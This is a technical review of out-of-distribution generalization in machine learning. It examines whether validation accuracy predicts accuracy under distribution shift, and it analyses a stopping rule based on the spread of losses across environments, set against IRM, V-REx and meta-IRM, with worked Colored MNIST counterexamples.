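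Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed negative trends between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy because of how they sampled models. When they plotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and combined all ten starting networks, the points formed a vertical band and the negative trends were no longer visible. Tuning every model for validation accuracy can hide the trends in a similar way. They criticise a benchmark study that found no correlation between the two accuracies among methods that all scored 98–99% on the training distribution, because the study had discarded the models that could have revealed a trade-off.

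Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one, a language model sorted scientific abstracts into 172 subject categories, and the test papers came from a different period. Another was Waterbirds, where the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy was often not the one with the best worst-group accuracy. Selection by average accuracy did fail in these cases, but we can't estimate how often it fails in practice from six datasets chosen from research on distribution shift. Waterbirds has an artificial spurious correlation, and on Camelyon17 the clearest trends came from models that few people would train. Teney and colleagues also say that the frequency is difficult to estimate.

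The size of the shift probably explains much of the disagreement with Miller and colleagues. Teney and colleagues suggest an informal ordering. Under a mild shift, such as a newly collected version of ImageNet, the correlation is positive. As more of the useful features become unreliable, the correlation disappears and then turns negative. Under the most severe shifts, no model does well in the new environment, so the choice of model hardly matters. Users don't know in advance where their task falls in this ordering.

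### Do the benchmarks contain harmful spurious correlations?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the positive correlations do not show that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. They derived conditions under which a new environment exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line, so in their view most of these benchmarks do not test what their designers intended.

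An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states the condition more concretely. The spurious correlation must reverse in the new environment or become weak enough compared with the noise.

Colored MNIST shows how much the correlation between colour and label must weaken before average validation performance favours the wrong model. Suppose colour disagrees with the label on a share p of the test images. A model that uses colour is right on 1 − p of them, and a model that uses shape is right on 75%. If p is 22%, the test environment differs from both training environments, but colour is still the better guide. The model with the higher validation accuracy then also has the higher test accuracy, and a benchmark built this way would make relying on colour look harmless. Shape becomes the better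 choice once p exceeds 25%, or about 23% if we compare losses instead of accuracies, even though colour still agrees with the label on most images at that point.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, but many of the patients in the images already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it. The model would fail on undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need it. Testing it at a second hospital would not expose this failure if that hospital's X-rays also came mostly from treated patients.

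This argument weakens the inference from good benchmark results to safe selection, but it doesn't establish that selection usually fails. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend giving priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Such benchmarks make sense for testing whether a method can resist spurious correlations, but using them to estimate how often validation accuracy misleads would be circular, since researchers would have picked them for that property. An estimate would need a representative sample of the environments in which people use their models, which none of these studies has.

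### Failures within a good average

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also coexist with a negative one in a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such parts in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. Their method, OODSelect, has three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training environments, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from them.
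2. Record which examples from the new environment each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible.

The largest effect was on chest X-rays, where models had to decide whether an image showed any abnormality. The test environment contained 71,433 images from a hospital system not used in training. The correlation between validation and test accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77%). Models with higher validation accuracy therefore tended to do worse on this subset, and must have done enough better on the other 16,433 images to tend to score higher overall.

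The size of the affected subset varied greatly between datasets. Here is the largest one that Salaudeen and colleagues found with a correlation of −0.3 or below:

| Dataset | Task | Approximate share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any abnormality or none | 75% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or non-toxic comments | 50% |
| Camelyon17, two test hospitals | Tumour or normal tissue | 25% and 40% |
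| VLCS | Objects in four photograph collections | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | Animals at new camera locations | 25% |
| PACS | Objects in sketches, after training on other styles | 6% |

A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues evaluated each subset with models that had not been used to select it. The pattern for chest X-rays persisted, though with a different strength, when the selection and evaluation models came from different architecture families. On random subsets, the correlation stayed positive, as on the full set. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected subsets are not merely collections of hard or mislabelled examples.

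It is less clear what the images in a subset have in common. For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues found differences in sex, race and medical devices. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was present in 68% of the subset, compared with 61% overall. These differences are modest, and most of the other datasets lack this information. A negative correlation is also only indirect evidence of a spurious feature, because the method never identifies the feature.

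These results are consistent with choosing by average validation accuracy if the goal is the best average in the new environment. With a correlation of 0.86, picking the X-ray model with the highest validation accuracy will usually give a good average there. But that model can still be a poor choice for a large group of patients, and neither the average validation score nor the average test score would show it.

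### Large pretrained models

Most current image classifiers start from a large pretrained model, which complicates the evidence. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues studied models based on CLIP, a network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Before any further training, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched its representation of the correct label's text. Then, for each of five DomainBed datasets, they fine-tuned the model on all but one environment and tested it on the one left out.

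The initial match strongly predicted the final result. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the worst-matched images and nearly perfect for the best-matched ones. All the methods tested did poorly on the poorly matched images, and recent methods did no better there than a combination of older ones. On the well-matched images, some methods did better than a model trained on the test environment itself.

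Much of the improvement in average scores since DomainBed therefore comes from what models learned before fine-tuning. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) also warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* that web-scale training data cover so many kinds of image that they may include the supposedly new environment. A high score in that environment could then reflect earlier exposure rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar data.

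Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models on OODSelect's subsets, without fine-tuning. The negative correlations disappeared, and the weakest correlation on each dataset ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not take this as evidence that such models resist spurious correlations. The models had not been trained specifically on either set of images, so both sets may have been new to them, or both may have been in their pretraining data. In either case, the comparison is no longer between a familiar environment and a new one.

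## How does stopping on the spread of validation losses work?

Average validation performance on Colored MNIST keeps improving as the network learns colour, so it is not a good signal for when to stop training. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, which a programmer posted on GitHub before the original code came out, stops training once accuracy is acceptable in every environment, including the test environment. The programmer admitted that this was bad practice but could find no principled way to decide when to stop using only the training environments.

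An alternative is to reserve one environment for deciding when to stop, but IRM then needs at least four environments: two for training, one for validation and one for testing. Relying on a single validation environment may also lead to stopping at the wrong time. In *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (2022), the best time to stop varied between target datasets, with a standard deviation of about 21% of the stopping time chosen using validation data.

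The rule that Bae and colleagues proposed needs only the training environments.

### The rule

Suppose there are m training environments, each with its own held-out examples. At each check, let L_e be the model's average loss on the held-out examples from environment e, and let L̄ be the mean of the m losses. The spread is

s = √[ (1/m) Σ_e (L_e − L̄)² ]

Training stops at the first check where s is below a preset threshold τ:

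```
set the threshold τ
repeat:
    train until the next check
    for each training environment e:
        L[e] = average loss on the held-out examples from e
    s = standard deviation of the values L[e]
until s < τ
keep the current model
```

With two environments, s is half the difference between the two losses. Some software divides by m − 1 instead of m, which makes s about 41% larger here, so the threshold has to be set for the formula being used.

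Patience-based stopping compares the current loss with the lowest loss so far, while the spread rule compares the current model with a fixed standard. The model may never meet that standard, so in practice the spread rule also needs a maximum number of epochs.

### What the spread measures on Colored MNIST

The two training environments differ only in how often colour disagrees with the label. Let A be a model's average loss on images where colour agrees with the label, and D its average loss on images where it disagrees. The loss is 0.8A + 0.2D in the first environment and 0.9A + 0.1D in the second. Half the difference is

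s = 0.05 × |D − A|

The spread is therefore one twentieth of the extra loss that a misleading colour causes. For a model that ignores colour, D equals A and the spread is zero. For the best colour-only predictor, D is 1.897 and A is 0.163, so the spread is 0.087, as calculated earlier.

In the test environment, where colour disagrees with the label on 90% of images, the loss is 0.1A + 0.9D. If misleading colours raise the loss, this works out as

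test loss = L̄ + 15s

For the colour-only predictor, most of the test loss comes from the second term, which selection by mean loss ignores. The factor of 15 depends on the test environment, and a user would not know it. The formula also requires that only colour changes between environments.

### Why the rule needs a safeguard at the start

A network that gives both labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693 in every environment, so the spread of its losses is zero. Because a network starts training close to this state, the rule as written could stop the run at the first check.

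The same thing happens with other measures that ignore a model's accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, 2026) tried choosing checkpoints by *calibration error*, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On OfficeHome, a collection of object images in four visual styles, this picked the untrained network in about 95% of runs, and accuracy in the new environment was around 2%.

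Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only checkpoints whose validation accuracy was within half a percentage point of the best in the run. On Colored MNIST, colour gives 85% accuracy across the training environments and shape gives 75%, so if a run contained both kinds of model, this filter would remove the one that uses shape, which is the one early stopping is meant to select.

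A fixed ceiling on the mean loss would work better here. Any ceiling between 0.562 and 0.693 excludes the untrained network but keeps the predictor that uses shape alone, whose loss is 0.562. However, we can set this ceiling only because we know how well shape predicts the label, which is usually unknown for real data.

### How meta-IRM trains

The stopping rule belongs to a particular training method. Meta-IRM adapts *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), a technique that trains a model so that a small update is enough to fit it to a new task. In meta-IRM, each environment plays the part of a task. One update of the parameters θ has four steps:

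1. For each training environment i, take a trial gradient step on that environment's loss, giving adapted parameters θ_i = θ − α∇R_i(θ). The number α sets the size of the step.
2. Measure the loss of θ_i in a different environment j. This is a *meta-loss*.
3. Add up the meta-losses, then add λσ, where σ is their standard deviation and λ is a weight.
4. Calculate how this total depends on the original θ, and update θ to reduce it. The trial parameters are no longer needed.

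As a formula, with β as the size of the real update and j drawn from the environments other than i:

θ ← θ − β∇_θ [ Σ_i Σ_j R_j(θ_i) + λσ ]

The gradient in step 4 passes through the trial step, so it involves second derivatives of the loss, which makes each update expensive.

The method exchanges environments because a trial step towards a spurious feature should help less in another environment, where the feature relates differently to the label. According to Bae, Choi and Lee, combining gradients from different environments cancels the spurious correlations and leaves the invariant features.

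This is only partly convincing for Colored MNIST. For a model that uses only colour and can adjust only its confidence, the best confidence is 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second. If the confidence starts at 50%, a training step on either environment raises it and lowers the loss in both. Steps on the two environments move the confidence in opposite directions only when it is between 80% and 90%, and by then the model already relies heavily on colour.

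The σ term discourages the use of colour much earlier, because the gap between the environments' validation losses grows as soon as the model starts to use colour. Bae and colleagues say the term encourages uniform performance across environments, and they credit it with more stable training and faster convergence.

### The training term is not the stopping rule

σ and the spread s are different quantities, though both are standard deviations of losses across environments. The rule computes s on held-out data and uses it only to decide whether to continue training. Meta-IRM computes σ on training data, after the trial steps, and the gradient of σ changes the parameters at every update. A user could use either one without the other.

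They are still closely related. With two environments and a small trial step, the meta-losses are approximately

R_2(θ_1) ≈ R_2(θ) − α∇R_1·∇R_2

R_1(θ_2) ≈ R_1(θ) − α∇R_1·∇R_2

The last term is the same in both, so it cancels when we subtract. To this approximation, σ is half the gap between the two training losses, and s estimates the same quantity on held-out data. Meta-IRM therefore pushes down nearly the same quantity that its stopping rule monitors. This makes a run more likely to reach the threshold, but it also makes the rule's contribution harder to isolate.

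### Results on Colored MNIST

Bae and colleagues compared meta-IRM with ERM, V-REx and IRMv1, the version of IRM that uses a gradient penalty. The table gives each method's average accuracies over ten trials. The fourth column is a prediction from the two training environments alone. A fixed model's accuracy changes linearly with how often colour disagrees with the label, so we can extrapolate from 10% and 20% disagreement to 90%.

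| Method | Accuracy at 10% disagreement | Accuracy at 20% | Predicted accuracy at 90% | Reported accuracy at 90% (test environment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.6% | 79.7% | 17.4% | 16.4% |
| IRMv1 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 71.1% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| Meta-IRM | 70.9% | 70.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |

The predictions are all within about one point of the reported results. The three invariance methods differ mostly in how much they still rely on colour. IRMv1 loses only 0.6 points between the first and second training environments. But the test environment is seven times as far beyond the second as the second is from the first, and the drop grows to 4.5 points. Small differences between environments can therefore matter a lot, at least when the new environment is much more extreme than the old ones.

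Meta-IRM was also more accurate than IRMv1 when Bae and colleagues made the task harder in two ways. With half as much training data, its test accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 61.3% for V-REx and 58.5% for IRMv1. With ten classes instead of two, it scored 73.4% and IRMv1 scored 58.6%. Its accuracy was much lower, at 54.5%, with a second spurious feature.

They then changed one part of the method at a time:

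| Version of meta-IRM | Accuracy at 10% disagreement | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Without the σ term | 73.0% | 64.2% |
| Without second derivatives | 62.6% | 59.1% |
| Trial step and meta-loss in the same environment | 89.3% | 13.6% |

Removing σ reduced performance in the test environment by 6.2 points, and the model still clearly depended on colour. Using the same environment for both steps reduced performance by 56.8 points and produced a model much like ERM's. Exchanging environments therefore has a larger effect in a full network than the calculation with a single confidence value suggests.

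None of these versions tests the stopping rule. Bae and colleagues do not compare their rule with stopping on the mean validation loss, so meta-IRM's advantage over V-REx could come from the training method, the moment of stopping or both. Saving every checkpoint from the same meta-IRM runs and applying both rules to each run would separate the two effects. Bae and colleagues also give no value for the threshold, so nobody can reproduce the original stopping points exactly.

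### The rule can stop only at models that training reaches

If no checkpoint in a run relies on shape, no stopping rule can find one. ERM on Colored MNIST probably gives such a run. Suppose the network first learns colour and gradually becomes more confident in it. If it gives the label that colour suggests a probability c, the spread is 0.05 × ln(c/(1 − c)), which rises with c:

| Confidence in colour | Mean validation loss | Spread |
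|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.572 | 0.020 |
| 70% | 0.484 | 0.042 |
| 80% | 0.431 | 0.069 |
| 85% | 0.423 | 0.087 |

If the network then learns to use shape as well, in the way that best fits the pooled data, the spread falls only to 0.068. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule could stop this run only near the beginning, while confidence is below about 73%. But every model in the table with confidence above 50% follows colour on every image, so it classifies 10% of test images correctly. If a safeguard rules out these early checkpoints, the rule can't stop this run at all.

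Moving from the colour predictor to the shape predictor raises the loss in both environments, from 0.509 to 0.562 in the first and from 0.336 to 0.562 in the second. Ordinary training does not favour this change, but V-REx does, because it minimises the sum of the environments' risks plus a weight times the variance of those risks. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), which introduced V-REx, acknowledges that lowering the risks can conflict with making them more similar, and that the method may need to increase the risk in the environment where the model does best.

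Even with a penalty, the invariant solution can be hard to reach. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the IRMv1 and V-REx objectives for a toy problem with two parameters. Moving from the ERM solution to the invariant one often meant increasing the objective first, which gradient descent tends not to do. The starting point therefore matters, and many Colored MNIST experiments begin with training that is close to ERM. In *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021), for example, the penalty starts at epoch 190 of 501. In such a run, one would expect the spread to rise while the network learns colour and to fall later if the penalty succeeds.

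*Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that training ERM past the usual stopping point on Colored MNIST lowered validation accuracy and raised test accuracy, though not with plain stochastic gradient descent. This doesn't necessarily mean that the networks switched to shape or that the spread returned to near zero. If memorised noise makes some of a colour-based network's predictions random, its test accuracy will rise from 10% while its validation accuracy falls.

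On other tasks, ordinary runs do contain better checkpoints. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares two checkpoints from the same 10,000-step runs, the one with the best average validation accuracy and the one that did best in the new environment. When the models combined three techniques for coping with new environments, choosing by validation accuracy captured about 53% of the available improvement over plain ERM in one scenario and 26% in another. A better rule could recover some of the rest, but these results do not show whether stopping on the spread would do so.

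### LightMIRM and later work

In *LightMIRM*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied meta-IRM to loan applications at a Chinese car-finance company. They treated provinces as environments, trained on applications from 2016 to 2019 and tested on those from 2020. They were mainly concerned with fairness. A model trained by ERM was much less reliable in some provinces than in others, so more equal performance was a goal in itself as well as a possible sign of invariance.

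Full meta-IRM was too slow because it evaluates each province's trial step in every other province. With M environments, one update takes about 2M² passes through an environment's data, by the paper's count. LightMIRM evaluates each trial step in only one randomly chosen province and reuses recent losses from the others, giving older losses less weight. This takes about 4M passes, so 30 environments need 120 passes instead of 1,800. On the company's computers, the time per epoch fell from 102 minutes to under 9.

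Jiang and colleagues measured performance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of people who repaid and people who defaulted, with higher values meaning better performance.

| Method | Mean KS over provinces | KS in the worst province |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.578 | 0.389 |
| V-REx | 0.576 | 0.400 |
| Meta-IRM | 0.578 | 0.407 |
| LightMIRM | 0.579 | 0.418 |

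The gains are modest and mostly in the worst province. LightMIRM keeps the σ term in its objective, but the published algorithms for both LightMIRM and meta-IRM run until a stop condition that is not specified. The ranking of the two methods depends on when training ends, because full meta-IRM was ahead in the early epochs and LightMIRM overtook it only after the ninth.

The σ term has thus had at least one later use, but the stopping rule doesn't seem to have caught on. Researchers working on similar problems have generally used other ways to end training:

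- *DAPDAG* (2022) checks each environment's validation score separately and stops when none of them has improved for a set number of epochs. It never compares the scores with one another, so a network that improves in every environment by learning colour would continue.
- *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) stops when validation accuracy reaches a threshold. The purpose was to compare methods at similar test accuracy, and the choice of threshold used test results.
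- *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains on Colored MNIST for a fixed 600 steps with IRM or V-REx, the first 400 of them with ERM, and selects the settings on data from the test environment.

### Rules that track variance over time

Some stopping rules also use a variance threshold but measure how the loss varies across training steps rather than across environments. Voronov, Khoroshikh and colleagues (2023), in *Is This Loss Informative?*, proposed one called DVAR for teaching an image generator a new object or style from a few pictures. The ordinary training loss is too noisy to show when learning has finished, because each step uses different random inputs. DVAR therefore measures the loss on one fixed batch of eight inputs after every step. It stops training when the variance of that loss over the most recent steps falls below a set fraction of its variance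 over the whole run. For one training method, Voronov and colleagues used the last 310 steps and a fraction of 15%.

DVAR made training up to eight times faster with little or no drop in quality, but it checks whether a loss has levelled off, not whether losses are equal across environments. Suppose a network trained on Colored MNIST has learned to rely on colour, and its losses in two environments stay at 0.509 and 0.336. The variance of each loss over time is close to zero, so DVAR would stop training even though the spread across environments is still 0.087. If both losses instead fall together from 0.65 to 0.60, the spread is zero throughout, but DVAR would continue because the losses are still changing.

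## Does equal loss across environments mean that a model is invariant?

Equal losses across environments do not generally mean that a model is invariant. A model can have equal losses in every training environment and still rely on spurious features, and its losses can differ even if it uses only stable features. The spread-based rule stops training when the validation losses are close together, so it treats equal losses as a sign of invariance. This inference is sound on Colored MNIST, provided the losses are also low.

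### The argument that equal losses are enough

Krueger and colleagues made the case for equal losses in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. V-REx minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f))

where β is a weight of zero or more. With β = 0 this is ERM, and a larger β pushes the risks closer together. The variance is the square of the spread, here computed on training data.

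The argument depends on extrapolating from mixtures of environments. A fixed model's risk is an average over examples, so its risk on a mixture of two environments is the same mixture of its risks on each. Krueger and colleagues extend this to weights that may be negative but still sum to one. On Colored MNIST, the test environment is 8 times the first training environment minus 7 times the second, since 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

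If both training losses equal L, the test loss is 8L − 7L = L. A model with equal losses at 10% and 20% disagreement therefore has the same loss at 90% and at every other rate. At 50%, colour carries no information about the label, so no predictor can have a loss below 0.562 there, and only the shape predictor reaches it. This makes 0.562 the lowest loss a model can have if its two training losses are equal, and the shape predictor is the only zero-spread model that achieves it.

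Equal loss across environments does not by itself mean that a model is invariant. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Colored MNIST with an objective that pulled the losses in both training environments towards the same preset value, first 0.5 and later 5,000. The best accuracy was almost the same whether the digit was informative or noise, so the network had ignored the digit. At epoch 100 it predicted the label associated with the colour, and at epoch 200 it predicted the opposite label. A colour predictor with the same confidence on every image has unequal losses in the two environments, so this network must have varied its confidence between images or equalised the losses only roughly.

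When the losses are nearly equal across environments, their variance is the square of a small number, so using colour slightly adds almost nothing to the V-REx penalty but lowers the mean loss. V-REx with a finite β therefore still uses a little colour. By our calculation, β must exceed about 89 before shape alone scores better than the ERM mixture of shape and colour, and even then some predictor between the two scores better than either.

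Xie and colleagues instead minimise the mean loss plus λ times the standard deviation of the losses. On Colored MNIST, if a model has a higher loss in the first environment, this objective equals its loss in an environment where colour disagrees with the label on 15% + 5% × λ of the images. When λ reaches 7, that rate is 50% and the best model is exactly the shape predictor.

The recommended λ is much smaller, at 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of training environments, or 1.39 for two. This corresponds to 22% disagreement, where colour is still the better guide. The recommended value is meant to bound the average loss over environments drawn from the same source as the training ones, and the reversed test environment is far outside that range.

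### Two theorems about causes

Krueger and colleagues also proved that equal risks can force a model to learn how the label arises from its direct causes. They make three assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The environments differ only through interventions on the inputs. An intervention changes how an input arises, for example by fixing it at a set value, and leaves the way the label arises from its causes alone.
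- Prediction is equally difficult everywhere, meaning that the best achievable expected loss is the same for every value of the inputs.

Their first theorem covers linear relationships and squared error. Let α_j be the difference between the true weight of input X_j and the model's weight, and suppose an intervention fixes X_j at the value x. The model's error is then α_j x + r, where r collects the noise and the errors from the other inputs. Its risk is

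α_j² x² + 2α_j x E[r] + E[r²]

This is quadratic in x, so at most two values of x can give the same risk as the original data. With three distinct interventions on X_j, at least one risk must differ unless α_j is zero. The proof applies this to the last wrongly weighted input in the causal order, so that setting its value doesn't affect any other wrongly weighted input. The theorem requires three interventions on each input, or 30 environments for ten inputs.

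The second theorem drops the assumption of linearity but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. A model that outputs the true probabilities has equal risks, because the label depends on its causes in the same way everywhere and all inputs are equally difficult. Any other model is wrong at some input x. An intervention that fixes the inputs at x creates an environment where the model makes that mistake on every example, so its risk there is higher than that of the true probabilities. Krueger and colleagues present this theorem only for insight, since it requires infinitely many environments.

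*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls the aspects of an image that determine its label *core factors*. Its proposition is that an invariant model, meaning one that uses only core factors, has the same cross-entropy loss in every environment, provided the core factors have the same distribution in each. The paper also suggests the converse, that matching the losses encourages a model to be invariant. Stopping training based on the spread of losses relies on this converse, which the proposition doesn't prove.

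### V-REx on Colored MNIST

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the worst environment's loss | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Krueger and colleagues' results show that equalising the risks helps much more than lowering the worst one. The network in the second row still relied on colour, because colour gives a lower loss than shape even in the environment where colour is less reliable.

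However, Krueger and colleagues strike through the V-REx and IRM results because the settings were tuned on the test set. They took those settings from the original IRM experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arjovsky and colleagues had picked the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. When Krueger and colleagues instead ran V-REx in DomainBed and chose settings on pooled validation data, it averaged 52.1% over the three Colored MNIST environments, against 52.0% for ERM. The 68.7% shows that equalising risks can lead a network to use shape, but not that a user could find the right settings without test data.

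One critical setting was when to increase the penalty's weight. Increasing it after about 100 epochs worked best, once the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise examples. A network that has memorised its training set has a loss near zero in every environment, so its training losses are nearly equal whatever features it uses. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM alone eventually drove the V-REx penalty down in this way. Bae and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the spread on held-out data.

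### When the environments are too similar

If colour disagrees with the label on 15% of images in both training environments, the colour-only predictor has a loss of 0.423 in each. The spread is then zero, which meets any stopping threshold, but the predictor's loss is still 1.724 when colour disagrees with the label on 90% of images.

No other test on these data would do better, because the two environments have the same distribution, like the random halves of a single dataset mentioned earlier. The solution is to find environments in which the spurious correlation differs. For this predictor, the spread is 0.87 times the difference between the two disagreement rates, so rates of 14% and 16% give a spread of only 0.017. The rates must differ by almost six percentage points for the spread to reach 0.05.

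IRM depends on the same variation. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which tests IRM on text classification, varies the strength of the spurious correlations between training environments. Users of existing data can't do that, but dividing the data differently, say by scanner or year instead of by hospital, may reveal more variation. Too little variation may also explain some weak benchmark results. Xie and colleagues saw no consistent gain over ERM on VLCS and suggested that its four photograph collections may not be diverse enough.

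### When some environments are harder than others

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped in one environment and 30% in the other. A predictor that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has losses of 0.507 and 0.617. Their spread, measured by standard deviation, is 0.055, so a threshold of 0.05 would reject the predictor. If colour disagreed with the label equally often in both environments, the rule would accept a predictor that uses only colour and reject the one that uses only shape.

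Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. V-REx cannot distinguish a model that has learned too little from an environment that is inherently noisy, and it may make the model's predictions equally bad everywhere. Their analysis of a linear example shows that it can even select the wrong feature. Here is a simplified version, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + N_Y

X₂ = Y + N₂

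Suppose Y = X₁ + N_Y and X₂ = Y + N₂, where N_Y and N₂ are independent noise. Predicting Y from X₁ leaves an error due only to N_Y, and predicting it from X₂ leaves an error due only to N₂. If only the variance of N₂ changes between environments, choosing the predictor with equal risk across them correctly gives X₁. If only the variance of N_Y changes, the same rule gives X₂, which is an effect of Y, not a cause.

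The experiments are consistent with this. V-REx did about as well as IRM when the noise in the effects varied, but badly when the noise in the target varied. In one task where the target noise varied, its mean squared error on the weights of the non-causal inputs was 19.2, compared with 0.1 for IRM. Qiao and Low found V-REx resistant to flipped labels on synthetic data, but they applied one noise level to the whole dataset, so their result doesn't cover target noise that varies.

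IRM does well in the linear example because noise added to Y leaves its average value for a given X₁ unchanged, but flipping labels at different rates changes that average. With 20% and 30% noise, the label matches the shape 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, so the best confidence for a prediction from shape differs, and shape no longer satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. Bae and colleagues tested smaller differences in noise, up to five percentage points, and found that IRMv1's test accuracy fell as the difference grew while meta-IRM's stayed roughly steady. Kamath and colleagues calculated that shifting the noise and colour rates by at most half a percentage point could leave a strict linear form of IRM with a predictor that ignores its input.

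Losses can also differ when the label depends on the features in the same way everywhere. Suppose some digits are clear, with 5% of their labels flipped, and others are ambiguous, with 45% flipped. A predictor that gives each label its correct probability has a loss of 0.199 on clear digits and 0.688 on ambiguous ones. If 60% of the digits are clear in one environment and 40% in the other, its losses are 0.394 and 0.492, a spread of 0.049. The predictor is invariant, and only the mix of cases differs, as it would if one hospital received more difficult cases than another. The predictor would pass a calibration check in both environments, because its confidence matches how often it is right.

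When the noise differs between environments, a user can subtract an estimate of the unavoidable loss from each environment's loss before computing the spread. With 20% and 30% label noise, the lowest possible losses when predicting from shape are 0.500 and 0.611. Subtracting them reduces the shape predictor's spread from 0.055 to 0.0003.

Those numbers are hard to estimate. Krueger and colleagues tried using the variance of Y in each environment as the baseline, but this did not fix the problem and made V-REx worse where it had worked before. A likely reason is that the variance of Y includes variation that the inputs explain, so the correction is wrong if the inputs also vary more in some environments.

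Training a separate model in each environment and subtracting its loss would be worse, because that model would use colour too. On ordinary Colored MNIST, subtracting this baseline would reduce the spread of the ERM mixture of shape and colour from 0.068 to about 0.001, so the mixture would pass. A safer estimate comes from information that doesn't depend on the features, such as a second label for each example. If two annotators independently make errors at the same rate, they disagree on 32% of examples when that rate is 20% and on 42% when it is 30%.

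### When two spurious features balance each other

The most serious counterexample has two spurious features. Suppose we colour each digit and also add a small patch in one of two corners, so that both the colour and the patch's position predict the label. In one environment, colour is wrong 10% of the time and the patch 20%. In the other, these rates are swapped. The two cues' errors are independent.

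A predictor that gives them equal weight is confident when they agree and undecided when they don't:

| Cues that are right | Probability given to the correct label | Share of images in each training environment | Share when both cues are wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 97.3% | 72% | 1% |
| One | 50% | 26% | 18% |
| Neither | 2.7% | 2% | 81% |

The loss is 0.272 in both training environments, so the spread is zero. But the predictor ignores the digit, and its loss rises to 3.05 in the new environment. The extrapolation argument does not cover the new environment, because the error rates add up to 30% in every weighted combination of the two training environments and to 180% in the new one.

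Checking calibration does not reveal the problem with this predictor either, because it is calibrated in both environments. When the cues agree, it assigns a probability of 97.3% to its predicted label and is right 97.3% of the time. When they disagree, it assigns 50% to each label, and each label occurs half the time. The predictor also satisfies the IRM constraint. If the feature is the number of cues pointing to label 1, the average label for each value of the feature is the same in both environments, which is the condition for invariance given earlier.

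The instability is visible only among images where the two cues, colour and patch, disagree. The label follows colour in 69% of those images in one environment and 31% in the other. Checking calibration separately for each combination of colour and patch would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to suspect those two cues.

ERM produces this kind of solution. In the pooled data the two cues are equally reliable, so the best predictor gives them equal weight and uses the digit mainly when the two cues disagree. We calculate that its loss is 0.228 in each training environment and 2.61 in the new one. Its mean training loss is the lowest possible and the spread is zero, so it minimises the V-REx objective for every value of β.

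The losses can be equal even when the error rates don't mirror each other. Suppose the patch is wrong 15% of the time in the second environment instead of 10%. A predictor can compensate by giving the patch more weight, so that it assigns the patch's label a probability of 67% when the cues disagree and 96% when they agree. Its loss is 0.325 in both training environments and 2.74 in the new one. A calibration check would now reveal the problem, because the patch is right in only 31% of the disagreements in the first environment, not 67%.

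A spurious predictor can satisfy equal loss by accident more easily than it can satisfy calibration. With two environments, equal loss is a single equation, which a predictor with several adjustable weights can usually solve without becoming invariant. Calibration imposes a condition for every probability the model outputs.

More varied environments help even in the symmetrical case. If we add a third environment in which both cues are wrong 20% of the time, the equal-weight predictor has a loss of 0.384 there, and the spread of its losses across the three environments rises from zero to 0.053.

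### The experiment with colour and a patch

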